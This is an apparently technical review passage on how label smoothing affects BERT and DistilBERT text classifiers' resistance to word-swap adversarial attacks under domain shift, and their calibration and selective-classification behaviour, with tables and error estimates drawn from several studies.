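| SemAttack | 57.4 | 27.6 | 32.4 |
| Gradient-based | 12.9 | 5.1 | 15.4 |
| BAE | 10.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| TextFooler | 6.4 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

Under BAE and SemAttack, the model trained on SST-2 gained almost as much from smoothing on restaurant reviews as on film reviews. Most of the apparent loss of benefit under these attacks therefore comes from training on SST-2, which gave smaller gains even in-domain. Under TextFooler and the gradient-based attack, at least two-thirds of the gain disappeared when the test text changed from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

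DistilBERT's results are similar. Under TextFooler, the model trained on SST-2 gained 6.5 points on SST-2 and 1.8 on Yelp. Under BAE, it gained more on Yelp (5.3 points) than on SST-2 (2.8).

Length may explain part of the loss under TextFooler, since a 133-word review has far more possible swaps than a 17-word sentence. It cannot explain all of the loss, because smoothing helped the model trained on Yelp resist TextFooler on equally long reviews. Smoothing may also control the logit gap only on inputs similar to the training data, a possibility Shafahi and colleagues raised for images.

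The TextFooler figures look even less impressive as counts. Of 1,000 Yelp reviews, BERT trained on SST-2 still classified 4 correctly after the attack without label smoothing, and 16 with it.

### No black-box gain after training on MR

The results for MR and SST-2 are the clearest exception to smoothing protecting models out of domain. Under TextFooler, the ordinary and smoothed BERT models each classified 72 of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly. Smoothing had hardly helped BERT against TextFooler on MR either, so the change of dataset did not cause this failure. On MR, smoothing raised BERT's accuracy by 0.5 points under TextFooler, 0.9 under BAE and 6.8 under SemAttack. On SST-2, the changes were 0.0, −0.3 and 6.6 points.

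When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 and attacked it on the same 872 sentences, smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate by 7.5 points, so the sentences aren't the cause either. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the training data, possibly because MR is too small for wide logit gaps to develop.

Changing the training data also affected robustness without smoothing. The ordinary BERT trained on MR kept 8.3% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary BERT trained on SST-2 and 10.2% for the smoothed one. Under BAE, however, the model trained on MR was easier to fool than the one trained on SST-2. A gain against one attack may therefore be a poor indicator of general robustness.

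### A small gain on MNLI, with a loss of accuracy

For sentence pairs, smoothing reduced the success of black-box attacks more out of domain than in domain. With BERT trained on SNLI, it lowered TextFooler's success rate by 2.0 points on MNLI and 0.35 on SNLI, and BAE's by 1.8 and 0.13 points. SemAttack's success rate fell less on MNLI (1.0 point) than on SNLI (7.2 points).

Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered MNLI texts, by 1.3 points for BERT and 3.3 for DistilBERT, while neither model lost more than 0.4 points on SNLI. The table shows how many of 1,000 MNLI texts each model classified correctly.

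| Condition | BERT, ordinary | BERT, smoothed | DistilBERT, ordinary | DistilBERT, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 734 | 721 | 654 | 621 |
| TextFooler | 38 | 52 | 36 | 46 |
| BAE | 128 | 139 | 146 | 152 |
| SemAttack | 2 | 9 | 4 | 20 |

With smoothing, DistilBERT correctly classified 10 more texts under attack by TextFooler and 6 more under attack by BAE, but it misclassified 33 more texts when there was no attack. Smoothing would therefore do more harm than good unless attacks were very common.

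The loss of accuracy can also lower the attack success rate without making any text harder to attack. BAE fooled the ordinary DistilBERT on 508 of 654 texts. If smoothing did nothing except make the model misclassify 33 of those 508 before the attack, BAE would succeed on 475 of 621 texts, or 76.5% instead of 77.7%. This would account for 1.2 of the 2.2 points by which BAE's success rate fell.

### Weaker smoothing

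Yang and colleagues also tested α = 0.1 on two of the three pairs, using only the black-box attacks. The table gives the fall in attack success in percentage points, so a negative number means the attack became more successful.

| Test data | Attack | BERT, α = 0.1 | BERT, α = 0.45 | DistilBERT, α = 0.1 | DistilBERT, α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
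| Yelp | BAE | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| MNLI | BAE | 5.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

On Yelp, weaker smoothing gave at most about a third of the gain from stronger smoothing. On MNLI, stronger smoothing also gave the larger gain under TextFooler, but weaker smoothing gave the larger gain under BAE. BERT's 5.4-point gain under BAE at α = 0.1 is the largest black-box gain in the out-of-domain tests.

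This result may come from a mislabelled or unusual model. The model's average confidence on texts that BAE had successfully altered was 49.3%, almost the same as the 49.45% at α = 0.45 and far below the ordinary model's 63.0%. DistilBERT's confidence at α = 0.1 was 56.2%, much closer to its ordinary value of 58.9%. Smoothing with α = 0.1 should not normally lower BERT's confidence as much as α = 0.45 does. (The original table labels DistilBERT's smoothed columns 0.45, but the accompanying text and the different figures indicate that this is a misprint for 0.1.)

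### How much could be chance

Yang and colleagues describe only the in-domain results as averages over three runs. The out-of-domain figures seem to come from single runs, since all 24 black-box success rates at α = 0 and α = 0.45 match a whole number of texts in one sample of 1,000 or in the 872 sentences of SST-2. The in-domain accuracy of 97.73% on Yelp cannot come from one sample of 1,000, but it could be an average over three.

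The choice of test texts creates uncertainty that is easy to estimate. If an attack succeeds on a share p₁ of n₁ texts for one model and p₂ of n₂ texts for another, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Before the BAE attack on Yelp, the ordinary BERT classified 925 reviews correctly and the smoothed one 924. The attack succeeded on 63.68% of these reviews for the ordinary model and 60.71% for the smoothed one, a gain of 3.0 points from smoothing. The standard error of this difference is 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4.

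With about 900 attacked texts per model, the margin is widest for success rates near 50% and much narrower near 100%. These are the results for BERT, in percentage points:

| Test data | Attack | Fall in attack success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| SST-2 | BAE | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| SST-2 | SemAttack | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Yelp | BAE | 3.0 | 2.3 |
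| Yelp | SemAttack | 27.6 | 1.7 |
| Yelp | Gradient-based | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| MNLI | BAE | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| MNLI | SemAttack | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The white-box gains on Yelp and SST-2 are too large for the choice of texts to explain. The TextFooler gain on Yelp is small but probably real, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 survivors to 16 only about once in 85 comparisons. Neither black-box gain on MNLI is clearly different from zero. BERT's and DistilBERT's losses of clean accuracy on MNLI are also within the margin of error.

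These calculations treat the texts for the two models as separate samples. If both models were attacked on the same texts, the errors would probably be smaller, because some texts are easy or hard to attack regardless of the model. The calculations also leave out variation between training runs, which would make the true uncertainty larger. A second smoothed BERT trained with a different random seed could easily differ from the first by more than the 1.3 points that smoothing gained under TextFooler on Yelp.

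The gradient-based result is also not strictly comparable with the others. In that test, the ordinary BERT trained on SST-2 classified 88.6% of unaltered Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 92.5% in the tests with the other attacks. A new sample of reviews is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Yang and colleagues may have used a different trained model or cut the reviews to a different length.

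They also don't report correcting for the models' confidence. On two-class tasks, such a correction should barely change TextFooler's results. The white-box gains are more doubtful, because smaller logits can weaken white-box attacks without making a model more robust. On Yelp, SemAttack failed on 32% of the texts that the smoothed BERT had classified correctly, but TextFooler failed on less than 2%. If both attacks faced the same reviews, TextFooler succeeded on most of those where SemAttack failed.

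Limited search can have a similar effect. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared attacks of different strengths on a retrieval model, which scores how well a text answers a query. Adversarial training seemed to lower attack success much more when the attack was limited to 128 steps than when it had up to 512 and could try more variants at each step. The same could happen with label smoothing, so a stronger search might reduce the gains on Yelp.

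### How different the paired datasets are

BERT's clean accuracy was lower out of domain than in domain for only one of the three dataset pairs, although Yang and colleagues call the out-of-domain setting challenging and point to a significant drop in clean accuracy. BERT trained on SNLI scored 89.6% on SNLI and 73.4% on MNLI. BERT trained on SST-2 scored 92.0% on SST-2 and 92.5% on Yelp, where it trailed the model trained on Yelp by about five points. BERT trained on MR scored 84.4% on MR and 90.7% on SST-2.

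MR and SST-2 are hardly different domains. According to Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank is based on the film-review corpus that Pang and Lee introduced in 2005. Yang and colleagues cite the same corpus for MR. Christopher Potts, one of the treebank's creators, also says the treebank started from Pang and Lee's collection of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes.

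SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, which probably makes it easier than MR. Some of its test sentences may also be in MR's training set, which contains about four-fifths of the collection. If the two datasets were split independently, most SST-2 test sentences would be in that training set. Yang and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. The MR results are best treated as a second in-domain test, and the model may have trained on some of the test sentences.

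SST-2 and Yelp differ more clearly. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) describes SST-2 as pithy film reviews by experts, while Yelp reviews come from restaurant customers. But words such as "great" and "terrible" express the same sentiment in both, which may be why BERT's accuracy held up.

This weakness is common in the field. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the domain shifts in earlier studies were often too easy to measure robustness accurately. Researchers still use the datasets from those studies, though sometimes alongside others. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains on SST-2 and tests on Yelp as well as social-media posts, consumer product reviews and financial news. Attacking smoothed models on all four would show much better how far the protection extends.

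### Other studies of attacks and domain change

Other researchers have combined attacks with a change of domain, but they tested different defences or a different kind of transfer. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained ten models to detect biased text. They compared models fine-tuned only on 600 examples of the target task with models first trained on 12,000 examples of a related task. For example, a model might learn to detect hate speech before it learned to detect gender bias. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, a gradient-guided word-swap attack.

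The extra training raised the average attack success rate in 25 of 30 combinations of model and target task. For BERT on gender bias, the rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy rose by one point. A model can therefore become both more accurate on a new task and easier to attack. But these models had seen examples of the target task, unlike those of Yang and colleagues, and none used an output regulariser.

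Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on hate speech, then on political bias and gender bias, and tested it on hate speech again. A2T's success rate on hate speech fell from 30.6% to 21.6%, but mainly because the model already misclassified more texts without the attack. Clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9%, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%.

Two studies found better results with other defences under attack in new domains. *Mere Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2022) used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label. After training on Amazon book reviews, its model correctly classified 78.0% of 200 altered kitchen-product reviews, compared with 71.5% for BERT with an ordinary loss. With so few texts, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. The BERT baseline also did far better than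 BERT usually does under TextFooler, so the attack may have targeted a different model.

*Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) tested detectors of AI-generated text on unfamiliar domains. Its defence adds random noise during training. When synonyms replaced 20% of the words, the detector averaged 91.3% accuracy, the highest of the methods compared. Its accuracy was 68.7% on texts paraphrased by another model. Replacing a fixed share of words is a milder test than TextFooler, which searches for the most damaging swaps. Still, noise would be a natural addition to label smoothing, since on images the combination worked far better than smoothing alone.

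Defences against attacks can also improve accuracy on new domains. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) reports that adversarial training made BERT significantly more accurate on out-of-domain text, especially on MNLI. Label smoothing did not have this benefit in experiments by Yang and colleagues, where accuracy on unattacked text changed little on Yelp and fell on MNLI.

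Conversely, training methods that improve accuracy on new domains may do little against attacks. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI and measured out-of-domain accuracy and robustness to attacks separately. Adding MNLI to the training data raised average out-of-domain accuracy from 61.7% to 63.3%, but the average number of queries the BAE attack needed to fool the model rose only from 53.6 to 54.4.

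Gokhale and colleagues also tried removing the 90% of training examples that were easiest to classify. This raised out-of-domain accuracy to 65.8% but cut accuracy on SNLI from 89.6% to 62.6%. On SNLI texts altered by fixed rules, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 64.3%, which they interpret as a severe loss of robustness. Most of that fall probably reflects the model's lower accuracy on ordinary SNLI texts, since it did no worse on the altered texts than on the originals. However, BAE needed slightly fewer queries to fool it, 51.1 on average. They ran all their attacks on in-domain data, so they did not test whether any of these methods protects a model on text from a new domain.

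## Calibration and abstention on out-of-domain text

Most of the out-of-domain text a classifier labels comes from ordinary users, not attackers. The classifier usually makes more mistakes on this text than on in-domain text, so its confidence should be lower too. In BERT and similar models, mild label smoothing often brings confidence closer to accuracy in a new domain, though temperature scaling at test time sometimes works equally well. Smoothing can also make confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong, but most of the evidence for this comes from image classification.

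### Measuring calibration error

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions, is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n is the total number of predictions and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, which fall into two bins. In the first bin, it labels 54 of 60 reviews correctly (90%) with an average confidence of 95%. In the second, it labels 24 of 40 correctly (60%) with an average confidence of 70%. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Average confidences of 85% and 50% would give the same ECE, because underconfidence counts as much as overconfidence.

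A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for spotting errors. The classifier above gets 78 of the 100 reviews right. If it made the same predictions with 78% confidence in each, its ECE would be zero, but we couldn't use its confidence to tell which 22 were wrong.

### Label smoothing and temperature scaling on BERT

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets and tested each model on a second dataset without further training. The pairs were SNLI and MNLI, QQP and TwitterPPDB, and SWAG and HellaSWAG. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora and TwitterPPDB contains pairs of tweets, both labelled by whether the two texts mean the same. In SWAG and HellaSWAG, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. HellaSWAG is designed to be hard for pre-trained models, and BERT's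 accuracy dropped from 79.4% on SWAG to 34.5% on HellaSWAG.

They used a smoothing factor of 0.1 but divided it among the wrong classes only. This is equivalent to a factor of 0.2 for two classes, 0.15 for three and 0.13 for four under the original definition, which divides the factor among all classes. They fitted the test-time temperature on held-out text from the training domain. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

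| Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, temperature | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, temperature | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
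| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Smoothing made calibration worse in-domain. The smoothed targets limit confidence to about 90% even on texts that are easy for the model, and confidence is lower still on harder texts. Average confidence therefore falls below the model's accuracy, which is about 90% on SNLI and QQP. In a new domain, accuracy drops, so the lower confidence is a better match for it.

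Smoothing beat temperature scaling in only three of the six out-of-domain comparisons, and the difference was large only on HellaSWAG. Temperature scaling did badly there because the temperature had been fitted on SWAG. Desai and Durrett report that the best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG but 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Smoothing is therefore most useful when no labelled text from the new domain is available. With such text, refitting the temperature might work equally well.

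The results for label smoothing combined with temperature scaling are hard to interpret. Temperature scaling raised the in-domain calibration error of every smoothed model, for example from 7.12 to 8.37 points for BERT on SNLI. A search for the temperature with the lowest calibration error could have kept T = 1, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the fitting may have had a different goal, such as matching the smoothed targets.

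Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million parameters, and ALBERT. They used the same kind of smoothing and also averaged over five runs. In-domain, temperature scaling again beat smoothing for every model. These are the out-of-domain errors:

| Model | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, temperature | MNLI, smoothed | TwitterPPDB, ordinary | TwitterPPDB, temperature | TwitterPPDB, smoothed |
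|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | 19.64 | 18.34 | 3.65 | 8.89 | 7.70 | 5.07 |
| BERT, 4 narrow layers | 15.61 | 12.92 | 6.17 | 10.03 | 8.07 | 5.28 |
| BERT, 4 wider layers | 14.55 | 11.16 | 6.82 | 9.01 | 7.50 | 6.32 |
| BERT, 8 layers | 15.43 | 9.38 | 6.91 | 8.84 | 7.62 | 5.37 |
| ALBERT | 8.36 | 8.13 | 4.18 | 8.05 | 7.69 | 6.78 |
| BERT, standard size | 7.25 | 4.06 | 4.98 | 7.59 | 7.09 | 7.06 |

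Smaller versions of BERT gained most from smoothing. For standard BERT, the main model in the attack experiments, temperature scaling was better than smoothing on MNLI and equally good on TwitterPPDB.

Smoothing also raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 out-of-domain comparisons. On MNLI, the standard BERT gained 1.5 points and the two-layer model gained 8.8. The two-layer model's accuracy with smoothing, 56.57%, is identical to the next model's without it, so it may be a copying error. Yang and colleagues instead found that smoothing lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. They used a much larger α and a sample of only 1,000 texts, so stronger smoothing or chance could explain the difference.

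The strength of smoothing matters even more for calibration. At α = 0.45, the value Yang and colleagues used against attacks, the target confidence for a two-class model is 77.5%. Their smoothed BERT, trained on SST-2, was 92.4% accurate on Yelp. If its average confidence was no higher than the target, its ECE there was at least 15 points. By the same reasoning, the ECE on SNLI was at least 19 points. The calibration benefits measured at mild smoothing may therefore not carry over to the models in the attack experiments.

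*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) also supports mild smoothing. It tested smoothing factors from 0 to 0.2 for predicting sentence difficulty in several languages. A factor of 0.1 worked best, and predictions got worse from 0.15 upwards.

### Newer models and other remedies

Later studies suggest that pre-training matters at least as much as the training target. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that larger pre-trained models were usually slightly worse calibrated in-domain but better calibrated out of domain. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that, before fine-tuning, RoBERTa is well calibrated at filling in hidden words, and argues that full fine-tuning erases features that would help when the domain changes. On images, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*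 (2025) found a trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted data, similar to the one that smoothing produces on text.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied smoothing to decoder models during instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. Every token in the vocabulary counts as a class at each position in an answer, so smoothing spreads α over as many as 256,000 classes. They tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with α = 0 or 0.1, and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

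Instruction tuning made the models overconfident. Label smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about one point. For models tuned on one of the datasets, smoothing lowered ECE on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 9.6 to 2.8 points for Mistral-7B, from 5.0 to 1.2 for Llama 3 8B and from 34.1 to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B. One set of Gemma results is identical to the Mistral results, which suggests a copying error. The comparisons did not include temperature scaling, which might have worked as well.

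Smoothing helped the 3-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less. Huang and colleagues explain that a model with a large vocabulary and a small internal representation cannot concentrate its probability enough to become overconfident, so smoothing, which penalises overconfidence, has little to correct. Gemma 2 2B does not fit this pattern, since it is small and has the largest vocabulary but gained the most. They attribute its gain to a cap on its logits, but a cap should also make extreme confidence harder to reach.

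*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including some that were unlikely to appear in the tuning data. It also proposed label smoothing as a remedy.

Many language models are further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of matching target text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibration on familiar data after cross-entropy training, but none to expect it after reinforcement learning. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) says that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can harm calibration, and that temperature scaling is a common fix. Any calibration gained from label smoothing during instruction tuning may therefore be lost in the finished model.

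### Why better calibration can make abstention worse

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the text to a person. Coverage is the share of texts it answers, and risk is the error rate on those texts. What matters is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration can improve while this ranking gets worse, as in an invented example with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

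| Model | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Errors among the 80 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 92% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 76% | 79% | 3.4 | 20 |

The ordinary model is badly overconfident, but a confidence threshold of 95% removes all its errors. The smoothed model's average confidence (76.6%) is close to its accuracy (80%), but raising the threshold removes its correct answers before its wrong ones.

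In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this problem in image models. They trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs and to label each pixel of street scenes, changing only α between runs. Smoothing raised the error rate at low coverage, and a larger α raised it more. When they allowed an error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed models had to abstain on almost every image.

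They trace the cause to the gradient on the highest logit, which belongs to the predicted class. Compared with a hard target, smoothing changes this gradient by

- α − α/C if the prediction is correct
- −α/C if the prediction is wrong

A positive change pushes the logit down. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the change is 0.0999 for a correct prediction and −0.0001 for a wrong one, so smoothing pushes the logit down when the prediction is correct and barely affects it when the prediction is wrong. With two classes and α = 0.45, the change is 0.225 for a correct prediction and −0.225 for a wrong one, so smoothing also pushes the logit up when the prediction is wrong, by the same amount.

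If a model fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, the ranking of its answers by confidence would stay the same, because smoothing lowers high probabilities without changing their order. Smoothing damages the ranking where the model fits the data poorly, so the damage should be worse on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and colleagues tested this by mixing ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same kinds of objects. The table shows results for the most confident 10% of a network's answers on the mixture.

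| Training | Photographs answered | Error rate | Sketches answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

The network trained with label smoothing at α = 0.3 made 905 errors in this group, compared with 168 for the network trained without it, even though smoothing improved accuracy over the whole mixture.

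The paper's only text experiment was much smaller. It compared two LSTMs, an older kind of text network, trained on film reviews, one with hard targets and one with smoothed targets (α = 0.6). The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers. This agrees with the image results, but the experiment did not include BERT or a change of domain.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) provides more direct evidence on BERT. It compared label smoothing and several other methods with using an ordinary model's highest probability as a measure of confidence, scoring each by the area under its risk-coverage curve. It tested label smoothing on sentence-pair tasks, including with models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Most methods helped slightly in-domain and made a negligible difference out of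 domain. On datasets built to exploit known weaknesses of such models, every method did worse than the ordinary model.

Smoothing therefore did not clearly cause the same harm on out-of-domain text as it does on images. However, the area under the curve also falls when a model becomes more accurate, so a small gain in accuracy could hide a worse ranking. A better test would compare smoothed and ordinary models on texts that both classify the same way.

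Xia and colleagues largely repaired the ranking in their image models without retraining. They centred the logits by subtracting their mean, divided the largest centred logit by a measure of the overall size of the centred logits, and used this score instead of confidence. This method cannot help a two-class film-review classifier, because the centred logits are always d and −d, so dividing by their size gives every text the same score.

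### Smoothing each example according to how easily it is attacked

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly link calibration to vulnerability to attack in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, though only on images. They measured the smallest change that fooled an ordinary classifier on each test image, then sorted the images by that measure into ten equal groups. The easier a group was to attack, the more the model's confidence tended to exceed its accuracy, even on the unaltered images. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated.

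Their method, AR-AdaLS, gives each group its own smoothing factor:

1. Attack an ordinary model and sort the training and validation images into ten groups by how hard they are to attack.
2. Train for one pass through the data, starting with hard targets.
3. Measure confidence and accuracy on each validation group.
4. Lower the true-class target of the matching training group if confidence exceeds accuracy, or raise it if accuracy is higher. Repeat from step 2.

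The target changes by a fixed rate times the gap between confidence and accuracy. With a rate of 0.05, for example, the target for a group with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy would fall by 0.005. Easily attacked images generally end up with softer targets.

On small photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, ECE was 16.7 points with hard targets, 10.1 with ordinary smoothing and 6.4 with AR-AdaLS. On corrupted ImageNet images, the figures were 10.7, 8.1 and 6.9. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks gave about the same ECE as AR-AdaLS on the small photographs (6.5) and a lower one on ImageNet (4.2). On a 100-class set of corrupted photographs, ECE was 14.0 with temperature scaling and 16.3 with ordinary smoothing. AR-AdaLS beat temperature scaling, at 13.2, only when the researchers kept attacking the images throughout training.

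Qin and colleagues use attacks to decide how much to smooth, and they test calibration but not whether the model becomes harder to fool. Their method might also reduce the ranking problem, since it lowers confidence most on examples the model is likely to get wrong. Applying it to text would take many queries. Attacking all 67,000 SST-2 training sentences once would take about 11 million, assuming 166 queries per sentence, which is what TextFooler averaged on film-review sentences.

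### Accuracy, honest confidence and resistance to attack

Out of domain, a model can be accurate, well calibrated or hard to attack without having the other two properties. RoBERTa trained with label smoothing had an ECE of only 2.1 points on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa trained without it chose the right continuation 42% of the time. BERT trained on SST-2 with α = 0.45 was accurate on Yelp, but TextFooler changed its prediction on nearly every review it had classified correctly, and its confidence was probably far too low.

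Experiments that train BERT on SNLI and test it on MNLI have measured how label smoothing affects accuracy, calibration and robustness to attack, but not all in the same model. Smoothing raised accuracy in the experiments by Dan and Roth but lowered it in those by Yang and colleagues. It improved calibration in the experiments by Dan and Roth and in those by Desai and Durrett. TextFooler's success rate fell slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The calibration gains came from smoothing about a third as strong as in the attack experiments, so they do not show that the attacked models were also better calibrated.

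A test-time temperature could partly reconcile these aims. A developer could train a two-class model at α = 0.45, then use the temperature to raise its confidence to match its accuracy on labelled text from the new domain. The same word swaps would still fool the model, and its answers would rank in the same order of confidence, so any harm smoothing had done to abstention would remain.
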